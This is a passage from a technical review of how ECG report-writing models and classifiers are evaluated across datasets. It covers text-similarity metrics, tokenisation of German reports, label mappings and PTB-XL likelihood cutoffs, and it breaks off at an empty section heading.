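| ROUGE-L | 0.686 | 0.612 |
| METEOR | 0.714 | 0.701 |

Das and colleagues conclude that ECG-LENS generalises, but its scores on the Boston reports are surprisingly high. Wan and colleagues trained a GPT-2 Large model on 80% of the Boston dataset, and it scored 0.614 on BLEU-1 and 0.571 on ROUGE-L. ECG-LENS scored slightly higher on both, although its developers describe training it only on PTB-XL. It would have had to reproduce the machine-generated phrases in Boston's reports without having learned them.

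One possible explanation is that the developers fine-tuned the model on Boston data. The paper's main text doesn't rule this out, but some details suggest they didn't. They built the model's vocabulary only from PTB-XL reports, and for MERL's diagnoses they kept the confidence thresholds they had chosen on validation data.

It seems more likely that GPT-5.5 rewrote the Boston references too, a possibility the main text also leaves open. Both sets of references would then have had much the same style, which would explain why the MEIT baseline's BLEU-1 hardly changed between datasets (0.371 on PTB-XL and 0.352 on the Boston data). Rewriting both sets is a reasonable way to test whether a model reads unfamiliar recordings correctly, but the scores would not show how closely its output matches the Boston machines' original reports.

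Rewriting the reports may also have raised the PTB-XL scores. When the developers added this step to a simpler version of the model, BLEU-1 on PTB-XL rose from 0.475 to 0.558. If they also scored the output against the rewritten references instead of the originals, some of that gain came from the rewritten references being easier to match.

The MERL component is another reason not to treat the Boston test as fully external. Das and colleagues do not name MERL's pretraining data, but it was almost certainly MIMIC-IV-ECG. The successor model in *Knowledge-enhanced Multimodal ECG Representation Learning with Arbitrary-Lead Inputs* (2025) was trained on Boston reports, and Han and colleagues trained their own version of MERL on the Boston data to imitate earlier work. MERL may therefore have been trained on the test recordings and their reports. Adding its diagnoses made a large difference on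 PTB-XL, raising BLEU-1 from 0.572 to 0.651.

The comparison with other models appears to contain an error. ECG-aBcDe has the same BLEU-1, BLEU-2, ROUGE-L and METEOR scores on both datasets (0.388, 0.365, 0.521 and 0.421). Four matches to three decimal places are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so at least one set of scores is probably in the wrong table. Xia and colleagues' 2025 paper is not an obvious source for either set, because it evaluates answers to questions and does not use BLEU-1 or BLEU-2. The error doesn't affect ECG-LENS's own scores, but it makes the model's lead over ECG-aBcDe unreliable.

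Das and colleagues also developed a measure of diagnostic agreement, F1-ECGBERT, but report it only for PTB-XL. The evidence from Boston is therefore all word matching, which can't distinguish a left from a right bundle branch block very well.

### Comparing diagnoses instead of words

F1-ECGBERT uses four text classifiers, for broad diagnoses, finer diagnoses, rhythm and waveform shape. Each classifier labels both the generated report and the reference. The score is the F1 (the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV) of the generated report's labels, with the reference's labels taken as the truth. In the bundle branch example, the wrong report matches the reference on atrial fibrillation but gives left bundle branch block instead of right. Sensitivity and PPV are both 50%, so its score is 0.5. The correct report scores 1 if the classifiers label its abbreviations correctly. On PTB-XL, ECG-LENS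 scored between 0.702 and 0.768 in the four categories.

The measure depends on the accuracy of its classifiers. If they ignore "cannot be excluded" in both texts, a doubtful infarction counts as agreement. They can't score a finding that has no label, and they may work less well on another hospital's phrasing, which would bring back the problem the measure was meant to solve. A generated report can also match the reference and still be wrong, because the reference may contain errors.

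Khunte, Sangha and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based automated interpretation of images of electrocardiograms*, measured both text similarity and diagnoses. Their model, ECG-GPT, writes English reports from ECG images. They trained it on 2.9 million recordings from Yale's hospitals and validated it in seven settings, six of them outside Yale. To measure text similarity, they compared embeddings of whole reports, and they also calculated the similarity of randomly paired reports as a baseline. The median similarities were:

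| Test data | Report and its reference | Random pair | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale, held out | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Mount Sinai, images drawn from signals | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Mount Sinai, original images | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Houston Methodist, original images | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.04 |

In Houston, the model's reports were barely closer to the correct reference than two random reports were to each other, although Khunte and colleagues call the external results comparable to Yale's. Their description looks plausible if you read only the first column.

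The model still got many of the diagnoses right. The team searched each report for terms describing 26 conditions. In Houston, the model mentioned 84% of atrial fibrillation cases, 91% of left bundle branch blocks and 94% of right bundle branch blocks, compared with 86%, 86% and 94% at Yale. It wrongly mentioned each of these three conditions in less than 1% of the recordings without it. Much of the drop in similarity therefore probably came from differences in wording, even though both hospitals write in English.

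The model did worse on some diagnoses in Houston. Its sensitivity for sinus bradycardia fell from 87% to 59%, and it reported ventricular premature beats in 21% of the Houston recordings without that label, compared with 1.7% at Yale. The model may have reported premature beats that weren't there, or the search may have missed the terms that Houston's doctors use for them.

For PTB-XL, Khunte and colleagues ignored the reports and used the dataset's codes for six conditions:

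| Condition | Sensitivity, Yale | Sensitivity, PTB-XL | False-alarm rate, Yale | False-alarm rate, PTB-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 86% | 93% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Sinus tachycardia | 91% | 91% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Sinus bradycardia | 87% | 94% | 0.5% | 12.6% |
| Left bundle branch block | 86% | 94% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Right bundle branch block | 94% | 98% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| First-degree AV block | 79% | 71% | 2.2% | 3.7% |

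The high false-alarm rate for bradycardia resembles that of the Shanghai classifier CardioLoom, which is further evidence that PTB-XL's annotators often left slow heart rates uncoded. However, ECG-GPT's published AUROCs are not comparable with CardioLoom's, because a report contains only a yes-or-no answer for each condition.

In *Diagnosing as Cardiologists Do*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) also compared diagnoses. They tested LuminaECG, a report-writing model trained on Boston data, on PTB-XL without retraining. The model reads an image of the ECG on standard grid paper, with the main waves in different colours. The 4,396 PTB-XL recordings contained 2,569 instances of eleven serious findings, and the model's reports included 50.8% of these instances. It found 92% of atrial fibrillation cases, 78% of left ventricular hypertrophy cases and 70% of left bundle branch blocks, so it must have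 done much worse on some of the other findings.

LuminaECG's text scores look much better, but they come from held-out Boston recordings. Its BLEU-4 on these was 0.741, compared with 0.307 for the general-purpose model GPT-5.4. Some of that difference is due to style, because the reference reports followed the same structured format as LuminaECG's training reports, which GPT-5.4 had not been trained to reproduce. However, GPT-5.4 also missed diagnoses, detecting only 7.6% of the serious findings on PTB-XL.

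### Language-model judges and clinicians

A language model can also grade reports directly. In *ECG-LLM*, Selivanov, Jungmann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B rate reports from 0 to 2 for correctness, completeness and specificity. For PTB-XL, they gave it the original report as the main reference and an English translation as an aid. Unlike counting matching words, this kind of grading can accept "RBBB" as a right bundle branch block and penalise a missed infarction more than a missed minor finding.

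The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, may also score ECG-LLM's phrasing higher than its competitors', because it wrote many of the questions and answers used to train ECG-LLM. Selivanov and colleagues recommend the judge for screening and comparison, not as a replacement for cardiologists. Their results on PTB-XL and the Boston data are not external tests of ECG-LLM, because they trained it on both.

Clinician review comes closest to measuring what a hospital needs to know, but it is slow, and the published results are hard to interpret. A cardiologist judged 67% of a random sample of ECG-LENS reports fully correct and nearly all the others partially correct. The paper's main text doesn't give the sample size or the dataset the sample came from. If the sample had 100 reports, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 75%. "Partially correct" could mean that a report left out a minor axis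 deviation or that it missed an infarction. It is also hard to tell whether 67% is low unless the same cardiologist reviews the hospital's real reports too, ideally without knowing which ones a model wrote.

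## How much of a performance gap comes from report language and style?

Nobody seems to have published a test that isolates how much German reports lower the score of a frozen, English-trained ECG model. In related studies that changed only the text, the effects were mostly small. Translating Dutch and German hospital records into English raised AUROC by less than 0.01, and training an ECG model on cardiologists' reports instead of machine statements raised it by 0.002. Wording can matter more when the model reads text during the test. The AUROC of D-BETA, the zero-shot classifier trained in Boston, fell by 0.046 when testers replaced full English descriptions of each condition with names alone. If a classifier takes only the ECG signal as input, language can affect it only through its labels.

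### How a text encoder reads an unfamiliar word

A tokeniser splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and the text encoder has one learned vector for each piece. Tokenisers often split even English medical words into several pieces. *MedEIR* (2025), which introduces a medical embedding model, gives examples from a general-purpose tokeniser from the company Jina. That tokeniser splits "electrocardiogram" into "electro", "card", "io" and "gram", which hint at the meaning, but it splits "gastroesophageal" into "gas", "tro", "es", "op", "ha", "ge" and "al", which give no hint of it.

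The encoder's later layers combine the pieces, so a model that has often seen "gastroesophageal" in training can still learn what it means. A German word such as "niederspannung" (low voltage) is harder for an English model. It probably splits into pieces whose vectors the model learned from unrelated English words and that it has rarely or never seen in that order.

Even with a modern tokeniser, German needs about 30% more pieces per word than English. *Tokka-Bench* (2026), a comparison of tokenisers, reports an average of 1.3 pieces per English word and 1.7 per German word for gpt-oss, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. An older tokeniser designed for English, like the one in ECGTwin's text encoder, presumably splits German words into even more pieces.

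The number of pieces a tokeniser splits words into is a poor measure of how much a model's performance suffers. *MEDBERT.de* (2023) compares encoders on German radiology text. Its own medical model's tokeniser produced 1.18 pieces per word, while the tokeniser of GottBERT, a general German model, produced 1.75. GottBERT still performed about as well. This suggests that splitting words into more pieces does little harm if the model has learned the language.

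Inconsistent splitting of medical terms may be a separate problem. Many of these terms combine the same Greek and Latin parts, which helps doctors guess what a new term means. *How Important Is Tokenization in French Medical Masked Language Models?* (2024) points out that tokenisers often ignore these parts and cut common terms at arbitrary places. If a tokeniser cuts "tachykardie" and "bradykardie" differently, the model can't easily reuse what it learned about the shared ending.

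Abbreviations give the model even less information. German doctors often write "VHF" for Vorhofflimmern (atrial fibrillation), but in English text "VHF" usually means very high frequency radio.

### Why equivalent sentences can end up far apart

Training a model only on ECGs paired with English reports doesn't teach it to embed "vorhofflimmern" near "atrial fibrillation". The two terms may still have similar embeddings if the text encoder was pretrained on some German text. Otherwise, the embedding of a German report may depend more on its language, length and format than on the diagnosis.

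A large distance between translations does not always mean that the model has lost the meaning. Suppose that each German text has the embedding of its English translation, $t$, plus a shift $d$ that is the same for all German texts. Ignoring any rescaling, its similarity to a recording $x$ is

$$x^{\top}(t+d) = x^{\top}t + x^{\top}d$$

For a given recording, the second term is the same for every German text, so the model would choose the same diagnosis from a list of German descriptions as from a list of English ones, even if all the similarities were lower. A CLIP score would fall, as it did for ECGTwin on PTB-XL, although the model could still distinguish the diagnoses.

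A mixture of languages, as in PTB-XL, is a bigger problem. Suppose a recording has a similarity of 0.8 to the correct report and 0.6 to a wrong one when both are in English, and that the shift lowers the similarity of German text by 0.3. If the correct report is in German and the wrong one in English, the wrong one scores higher, at 0.6 to 0.5.

AUROC can change even without a mixture, because it compares different recordings and $x^{\top}d$ may differ between them. Real encoders are also unlikely to shift all German text equally, so they probably lose some of the meaning.

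### Multilingual encoders and clinical shorthand

Multilingual encoders reduce this problem by learning many languages with one vocabulary. *Multilingual BERT Language Model for Medical Tasks* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used example, multilingual BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. Its vocabulary has about 110,000 word pieces, compared with about 30,000 for the English BERT. Words that look alike in several languages share pieces, which helps the model give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings.

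Hospital notes, unlike Wikipedia, are often not written in full sentences. Luo and colleagues tested how much this matters with 1,838 Dutch patient notes. They compared the original multilingual BERT with two versions they had trained further on Dutch text, one on medical Wikipedia articles and European Medicines Agency documents, and the other on hospital notes. They then fine-tuned all three to predict from each note whether the patient should have an HIV test.

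On the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, the original model scored 0.412, the version additionally trained on general medical text 0.437, and the version additionally trained on hospital notes 0.469. The two additional training sets were similar in size, so the advantage of the hospital notes probably came from their content or style. If the test notes came from the same hospital, as seems likely, the model may also have learned that hospital's phrases.

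Danu, Rodríguez-Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *CardioLM*, found much less benefit from specialised text. They trained models to find diseases, symptoms, procedures and medications in cardiology case reports in seven European languages, not including German. Additional training on cardiology and other medical text made the encoders much better at predicting words in most languages, but changed the F1 for finding the terms by at most 0.04. Training one general multilingual model on all seven languages helped more, giving an F1 up to 0.13 higher than that of the best single-language model.

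The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Danu and colleagues mainly used published case reports, which tend to have more complete sentences than hospital notes. They warn that real clinical notes mix the local language with Latin and English terms, local abbreviations and brand names, and that multilingual models without clinical training are still sensitive to such differences. Both teams fine-tuned their models on labelled text in the test language, so we can't tell from either result how a frozen English model would perform.

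### Is alignment weaker on PTB-XL because of German?

In *Time Series, Vision, and Language*, Yashwante and Yu compared how well ECG signals, pictures of the signals and reports match one another in the Boston data and PTB-XL. They kept large pretrained encoders frozen and trained small networks, called projection heads, to map the three kinds of input into one space. They did this separately for each dataset, with 16,000 recordings for training and 4,000 for testing. One of their measures, the margin, is the average similarity of matching pairs minus that of mismatched pairs.

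Alignment was weaker on PTB-XL than on the other dataset for all three pairs: signal and report, picture and report, and signal and picture. The gap was larger for the pairs that included a report. Yashwante and Yu attribute the weaker alignment to the reports being in German and describe the signals in the two datasets as comparable.

The signal–picture result makes it very unlikely that language is the whole cause, because that pair contains no text. German could have affected it only indirectly. The researchers trained all three pairs together, so reports that were hard to match might also have made signals and pictures harder to align. On a different dataset, they found that adding a third type of input often weakened the signal–picture match. They could check whether this happened with the German reports by training on ECG signals and pictures alone, but they published that comparison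 only for the other dataset.

A simpler explanation is that PTB-XL's recordings are more alike. So many of its ECGs are normal that many mismatched pairs fit almost as well as the true ones. This would lower the margin for all three combinations in any language.

The study also doesn't test an English encoder on German text. For PTB-XL, the researchers used only Qwen text encoders, which are multilingual, and trained the projection heads on PTB-XL's own reports. Both choices should reduce any language effect. A frozen English-trained model could do considerably worse on the same text.

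### Style without a change of language

The same study includes a more controlled test of style, although not with ECGs. Yashwante and Yu trained models on graphs of data such as air quality and retail sales, each with a detailed English caption. They then tested the models with the captions shortened and the data unchanged. The table gives the average margin between data and text for nine combinations of encoders, calculated from their published results.

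| Caption in the test | Average words | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94 | 0.64 |
| Four phrases | 26 | 0.34 |
| Two phrases | 10 | 0.18 |
| One phrase | 3 | 0.10 |

The margin fell by almost half when the captions shrank to four phrases. Part of the drop is due to lost information, since a three-word caption can fit many graphs. The rest may be due to the models having learned only from long captions. Replacing machine-written captions with human-written ones of similar detail made little difference in either direction. This suggests that, for an ECG model, a change from full sentences to a few keywords could matter more than a change of author.

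Lewis and colleagues come closest to such a comparison for ECG reports. They trained the same ECG network once on Boston's machine statements and once on the cardiologists' reports, with the same frozen text encoder, MedGemma-27B. They then fitted a simple classifier on top of each network for 127 labels, including labels from PTB-XL. The average AUROC was 0.895 with the machine statements and 0.897 with the cardiologists' reports.

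The cardiologists' reports may be somewhat better training material than this suggests, because there were far fewer of them. They also differ from the machine statements in content, since cardiologists correct the machine's mistakes. The choice between them made little difference for most diagnoses. AUROC for anterior infarction, for example, was 0.969 with machine statements and 0.972 with cardiologists' reports. The difference was larger for sinus arrhythmia, a slightly irregular normal rhythm (0.898 and 0.941), but the test set had only 77 cases.

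These results cover only the effect of training on a different style of report. The finished classifiers took just the ECG signal as input, and Lewis and colleagues fitted them to each test dataset's labels. A model trained on machine statements could still have difficulty reading a cardiologist's report.

The small difference is surprising because *From Reports to Ontologies* (2026) argues that models learn little from matching recordings with ECG reports. According to the paper, the reports usually come from templates, and their embeddings are nearly identical for different recordings. It therefore favors training on standard medical codes instead.

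The argument is reasonable for reports that contain only "sinus rhythm normal ecg", but Lewis and colleagues' model, trained on machine reports, did well. It had an AUROC of 0.928 on a set of 98 labels, while MERL, D-BETA and MELP, which were also trained on Boston's machine statements, scored between 0.888 and 0.912. The models differ in their ECG networks, preprocessing and text encoders, so the higher score can't be credited to any one of these differences. The improvement does show that developers can get better performance from the same reports.

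### Translating hospital records

Electronic hospital records provide the best direct comparison between translation and multilingual encoders. Hur, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model*, used seven datasets: four from the United States, one in Dutch from the Netherlands, and two in German from Switzerland and Austria. They turned laboratory tests, medications and other events into text and trained models to predict outcomes such as death, kidney injury and length of stay.

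They handled language in three ways. The first was to use the original text with an English tokeniser, and the second was to use a multilingual tokeniser and encoder. For the third, a language model translated the Dutch and German words into English one at a time, with the surrounding text as context. They tried all three with two existing model designs, GenHPF and ReMed, and trained each model either on one dataset or on all seven together. The average AUROCs were:

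| Model and training data | Original text, English tokeniser | Multilingual encoder | Translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenHPF, one dataset | 0.766 | 0.763 | 0.767 |
| GenHPF, all seven | 0.777 | 0.774 | 0.785 |
| ReMed, one dataset | 0.776 | 0.773 | 0.776 |
| ReMed, all seven | 0.784 | 0.783 | 0.788 |

Translation made almost no difference when the researchers trained a separate model for each dataset. Even on the Dutch and German datasets, it changed ReMed's AUROC by at most 0.002. A model can evidently learn to use German words even with an English tokeniser, as long as its training data contain enough of them.

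When Hur and colleagues trained on all seven datasets together, translation raised AUROC by 0.008 for GenHPF and 0.004 for ReMed. The ReMed gain is smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs (0.005 to 0.006). They conclude that translation is more reliable than a multilingual encoder. The averages support this, but the differences are too small to matter much in practice.

With ReMed, AUROC rose by an average of 0.003 on the Dutch and German datasets and 0.004 on the American ones, so the benefit did not go mainly to the hospitals whose records needed translating. If the gain is real, translation probably helped because the same word for a drug or test appeared in data from more hospitals, which made it easier to learn from all of them at once.

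These figures probably understate how much performance a frozen English model would lose. All the models in the table that Hur and colleagues tested on Dutch or German records had also trained on such records. When the researchers moved a model to a new hospital, they fine-tuned it on at least 10% of that hospital's training data. Much of the text in these datasets was already in English, and many of the predictions depend heavily on numbers such as laboratory values.

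Word-by-word translation is probably good enough for the name of a blood test, but it may work less well for phrases in ECG reports such as "Zustand nach" (status post).

### Chest X-ray reports in Spanish and Chinese

*PadChest* (2019) is a chest X-ray dataset much like PTB-XL. It contains more than 160,000 images from Spain with excerpts from Spanish reports, and it maps its labels to standard medical codes so that people can use it regardless of language.

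As with PTB-XL, testing with these codes often involves no text in the original language, whether the model is an image classifier or a zero-shot model with English disease descriptions.

Spanish matters when the model takes the reports as input. *Med-UniC* (2023), which introduces a model for English and Spanish, uses one PadChest report to compare its tokeniser with that of CXR-BERT, an English chest X-ray model. The report begins "infitr alveor ambos camp pulmonar", a shortened description of an alveolar infiltrate (fluid or other material in the air sacs) in both lungs. CXR-BERT's tokeniser split the text into pieces from its English medical vocabulary, which the paper warns may damage the meaning. One report can't show how much accuracy a model would lose, and even a good Spanish model might handle such shortened words poorly.

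In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) tested transfer in the other direction, from PadChest to OpenI, whose reports are in English. Before training, they either translated the Spanish reports into English with GPT-4 or replaced them with short English phrases based on the labels. The model then had to find each image's report.

The model, which was trained on PadChest, did very badly at matching images to their reports on both datasets. In OpenI, with 6,800 entries, it ranked the correct report in the top ten for about 0.2% of images, compared with 0.15% by chance. In PadChest, with 15,000 entries, it did so for about 0.25%, compared with 0.07% by chance. Many reports have the same or similar wording, so some of the apparent mistakes were probably acceptable matches. The study cannot show an effect of language, because no version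 was trained on the original Spanish and the model hardly worked even on PadChest.

A test with Chinese reports gives a better idea of how a modern language model handles a different report language. *Ran Score* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating radiology reports, developed instructions for extracting 21 findings from English chest X-ray reports and then applied them unchanged to 150 Chinese reports. The language model Qwen3-14B reached at least 95% accuracy on 16 of the 21 findings in the Chinese reports, compared with 17 in the English reports.

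This small drop in accuracy may understate the loss, because a model that never reports a finding present in 3% of patients is still 97% accurate. For two common findings, lung opacity and pneumonia, accuracy on the Chinese reports was only 89.3%. The developers suggest that differences in terminology and style were responsible, though the reports also came from different patients. Qwen is a Chinese model, so its good results in Chinese are weak evidence of how well an English encoder would read German.

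A dataset with the same findings in two languages would allow a cleaner test. *PadChest-GR* (Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues, 2024) provides one for chest X-rays, in Spanish and English. Researchers could give a frozen model both versions for the same image, keeping the patients, machines and diagnoses the same.

### Translated ECG reports

*Let Your Heart Speak in its Mother Tongue* (2021) used Google Translate to detect the language of each PTB-XL report and translate it into several others. Some reports came back partly or wholly untranslated, so the researchers repeated the process until the software detected the intended language in more than 90% of the reports.

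Every version uses the same recordings, so these translations are a good starting point for measuring the effect of language. However, the researchers used them to train models to write ECG reports in several languages, which doesn't show how well a frozen English-trained model reads German.

ECG reports do not appear to be harder to learn from just because they are not in English. *Application of Contrastive Learning on ECG Data* (2025) describes a model trained on ECGs with Japanese reports, using a frozen medical language model as the text encoder. The model learned to match recordings with Japanese text, including detailed reports. The difficulty with PTB-XL more likely comes from a mismatch between the language a model was trained on and the language of the reports.

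## How much of a performance gap comes from differences in labelling?

Differences in labelling alone can lower a classifier's average AUROC by about 0.05 to 0.07, judging by an experiment on PTB-XL in which only the labels changed. The effect varies a lot between conditions. Cardiologists and machines mostly agree on atrial fibrillation, but much less on slow heartbeats, thickened heart muscle or the age of an infarction. Researchers add differences when they decide how certain a diagnosis must be to count and which labels in two datasets mean the same thing.

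### From a report to a label

PTB-XL's curators converted each report into SCP-ECG statements and assigned each diagnostic statement a likelihood based on keywords in the text. For "sinusbradykardie sonst normales ekg", they gave the normal ECG statement a likelihood of 80% because of the word "sonst" (otherwise). Wagner and colleagues set the likelihood to zero for all rhythm statements, including sinus bradycardia in this report, and for statements that only describe the form of the waves. A second cardiologist could later change the codes and likelihoods directly, so they don't always follow from the original text.

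Many researchers then use the dataset's five superclasses: normal ECG, conduction disturbance, myocardial infarction, hypertrophy and ST/T change (an abnormality in the part of the trace where the ventricles recover). None of these includes rhythm statements, so the recording with the slow heartbeat counts as normal.

Superclass names can be misleading. The infarction group's 6,886 statements include 413 of subendocardial injury, a sign of damage that need not be an infarction. The hypertrophy group leaves out "voltage criteria for left ventricular hypertrophy", a form statement assigned to 875 recordings.

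### How certain must a diagnosis be?

A researcher who wants yes-or-no labels has to choose a likelihood cutoff. The choice decides which of these phrases make a recording a case of infarction:

| Wording in the report | Likelihood | Any code counts | Cutoff 50% | Cutoff 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nicht auszuschliessen", "cannot rule out" | 15% | Yes | No | No |
| "möglicherweise", "likely" | 35% | Yes | No | No |
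| "wahrscheinlich", "possible", "Verdacht auf" | 50% | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Zustand nach", "consistent with" | 100% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The keywords treat German and English differently. "Möglicherweise" ("possibly") stands for a likelihood of 35%, but the English "possible" stands for 50%. "Wahrscheinlich" ("probably") stands for 50%, but "likely" stands for 35%. A cutoff of 50% therefore includes an infarction reported as "wahrscheinlich" but excludes one reported as "likely". In this way, report language can affect the score of a classifier that never receives text.

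Published studies differ in whether they count uncertain diagnoses as positive. *BiMa-ECGSR* (2026), which reconstructs missing ECG leads, counts every diagnostic code regardless of likelihood. *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026), a study of methods for explaining classifiers, uses an 80% likelihood cutoff. A recording whose report says that an infarction cannot be excluded would be labelled positive under the first rule and negative under the second.

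A high cutoff doesn't guarantee reliable labels. *Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (2020) compared the likelihoods with a model's uncertainty and found that the two mostly matched, but with many outliers at 100%. The paper suggests that annotators were overconfident about seemingly obvious findings. The keyword table may also have contributed. English-speaking doctors often use "consistent with" as a hedge, and "Zustand nach" can refer to an old infarction no longer visible in the trace.

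A likelihood cutoff can also remove whole conditions by accident. Atrial fibrillation is a rhythm statement, so all 1,514 cases in PTB-XL have a likelihood of zero, and a cutoff applied to every code would remove them all. The PTB-XL+ supplement stores the same statements with a certainty of 100.

### What label maps lose

Label maps have to connect several coding systems. Most of the public ECG datasets from the PhysioNet challenges use SNOMED CT, a general medical terminology with numeric codes. In *A large-scale multi-label 12-lead electrocardiogram database with standardized diagnostic statements*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022) labelled their Chinese data with 44 statements and 15 modifiers recommended by American heart associations. Since 2018, cardiologists in the Brazilian network behind *CODE-II* have chosen from 66 fixed classes instead of writing free text, so nobody has to interpret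 their phrasing afterward.

To build a map, researchers list the codes that count as each label and decide how to handle codes that fit only partly. *BiMa-ECGSR* accepts either of two SNOMED CT codes as a ventricular premature beat. If a recording has a code that covers both atrial fibrillation and flutter, the study treats fibrillation as unknown, not absent. *Comparative Analysis of Data Augmentation for Clinical ECG Classification with STAR* (2025) had a cardiologist review its map and excluded recordings with conflicting labels from training. Both approaches avoid some false labels, but they may also make the remaining cases easier than those in a hospital.

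Merging related codes can greatly change how many recordings a label covers. PTB-XL has 542 recordings with complete right bundle branch block and 1,118 with the incomplete form. *BiMa-ECGSR* keeps them separate, while *Beyond Local Inspection* combines them because they have the same characteristic shape in the same leads. The combined label has about three times as many cases as complete block alone.

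Other label mappings change the meaning of a finding. For CPSC2018, Yu and colleagues count "ST-segment elevated" as an acute infarction with ST elevation, although inflammation around the heart and harmless variants can also raise the ST segment. *Application of Contrastive Learning on ECG Data* maps Japanese report phrases to PTB-XL's superclasses and counts "borderline Q wave", "possible inferior wall infarction" and "suspected inferior wall infarction" as infarction.

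### Category matching in the MERL papers

Pham and colleagues reused MERL's label map for their tests between public datasets. PTB-XL's hypertrophy and infarction groups have no match in CPSC2018, so only three of the five superclasses remain. For the large Chinese dataset CSN, the map pairs PTB-XL's "normal ECG" with "sinus rhythm", which is a poor match because patients with an infarction or a thickened heart muscle are usually in sinus rhythm too.

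The map also pairs infarction in PTB-XL with infarction in CSN. But *Position* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate ECG models, lists infarction among 13 CSN labels with no positive cases. Unless the two teams read the codes differently, nobody can calculate an AUROC for that pair.

Partial matches may explain some of the low scores in these tests. The map matches PTB-XL's conduction disturbances with only three CPSC2018 labels, for first-degree AV block and complete right and left bundle branch block. These make up about a third of PTB-XL's conduction statements (1,875 of 5,772). The most common statement, left anterior fascicular block, is not one of the three. A classifier trained on CPSC2018 learns to treat recordings with this block as negative, which lowers its score on PTB-XL. This could partly explain why ECG encoders with a final layer trained on CPSC2018 scored only 0.56 to 0.62 on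 PTB-XL. D-BETA, the zero-shot model they were compared with, had an advantage because it had never learned CPSC2018's narrower definition.

Conditions can also drop out of an average when the label mapping leaves them with no cases. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Cross-Modal Fusion for Adult-to-Pediatric ECG Transfer*, trained a model called PEACE on Boston data and converted the labels of all their datasets to the same twelve categories. Under their mapping, PTB-XL had no cases of T-wave abnormality, low QRS voltage or long QT syndrome, so they left these three categories out of the PTB-XL average.

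However, PTB-XL has codes for closely related findings. Wagner and colleagues list 35 recordings with T-wave abnormality, 182 with low voltage and 118 with a long QT interval. The T-wave and low-voltage codes are form statements with a likelihood of zero, so a cutoff may have removed them. The long-QT code has a slightly different name and may have ended up in the broader ST/T group.

Leaving out difficult categories can raise a model's average score. On a Chinese dataset of children's ECGs, PEACE had an average AUROC of 0.916 over twelve categories after fine-tuning. Without the three difficult categories, the same model's average would be 0.934. The published PTB-XL average of 0.969, also from a fine-tuned model, covers only nine categories.

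### The same recordings with different labels

The best evidence on labelling comes from Strodthoff, Mehari and colleagues (2023), in *PTB-XL+, a comprehensive electrocardiographic feature dataset*. They ran General Electric's 12SL program on the PTB-XL recordings, which gave every recording a second set of labels. They mapped both sets to SNOMED CT and trained the same type of network once on each. The average AUROCs over 168 codes were:

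| Training labels | Tested on PTB-XL labels | Tested on 12SL labels |
|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL | 0.912 | 0.867 |
| 12SL | 0.867 | 0.939 |

Testing each network against the other set of labels lowered the score by 0.045 for the network trained on PTB-XL's labels and by 0.072 for the one trained on 12SL's. The patients, machines and signals were identical, so these gaps come entirely from the labels and the mappings between them.

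The second gap is particularly relevant to models trained on Boston's machine statements, because General Electric made some of the Boston machines. It is only a rough guide, though, because the 168 codes include both broad categories such as "heart block" and the specific diagnoses within them, so some disagreements count several times. Nobody has published the full gap between Boston and PTB-XL for the same codes, so we can't calculate what share of it comes from labelling.

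Strodthoff and colleagues also compared the two sets of labels for each finding. The last column gives the Matthews correlation coefficient:

| Finding | Cases in PTB-XL labels | Cases in 12SL labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 1,514 | 1,396 | 0.89 |
| Complete left bundle branch block | 536 | 566 | 0.88 |
| Infarction of any age | 5,469 | 4,174 | 0.63 |
| First-degree AV block | 793 | 1,240 | 0.52 |
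| Left ventricular hypertrophy | 2,132 | 1,256 | 0.44 |
| Sinus bradycardia | 637 | 3,476 | 0.38 |
| Acute infarction | 150 | 178 | 0.29 |
| Prolonged QT interval | 117 | 636 | 0.18 |
| Old infarction | 84 | 3,999 | 0.08 |

The conditions with good agreement are mostly the ones that classifiers from Brazil and Shanghai also recognised well on PTB-XL. For first-degree block, about 43% of 12SL's positive results are also labelled positive in PTB-XL, as calculated from the counts and the correlation. The share is almost the same for the Brazilian and Shanghai classifiers, which strengthens the suspicion that PTB-XL's labels miss many real cases.

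### How a perfect detector loses accuracy

Suppose a detector recognises sinus bradycardia without ever making a mistake. At its own hospital, annotators code every slow heartbeat, so its accuracy is 100%. The target dataset has 1,000 recordings, of which 160 show sinus bradycardia, but the annotators there coded it in only 30 and considered the rest unimportant:

| | Coded as bradycardia | Not coded |
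|---|---|---|
| Detector positive | 30 | 130 |
| Detector negative | 0 | 840 |

Although the detector is right about every patient, its measured accuracy falls to 87%. Its measured false-alarm rate is 13.4% (130 of 970), and only 19% of its alarms appear to be correct.

The effect on AUROC depends on which cases the annotators coded. If they coded the 30 slowest heartbeats, and the detector gives higher scores to slower ones, the AUROC is still 1. The hospital could then match the annotators' rule by raising the threshold. If they coded 30 of the slow heartbeats at random, the detector ranks a coded case above all 840 normal recordings but above only half of the 130 uncoded ones:

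$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{840 + 0.5\cdot 130}{970} = 0.933$$

No change of threshold would help in that case.

These proportions are close to PTB-XL's, where 12SL found bradycardia in 16% of recordings but only 3% are labelled with it. Measured against those labels, 12SL has a false-alarm rate of about 13.5%, compared with 12.6% for the report-writing model ECG-GPT and 15.3% for CardioLoom. Classifiers reach AUROCs of about 0.95 for bradycardia on PTB-XL, which may therefore be close to the best possible score.

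### Infarction and hypertrophy

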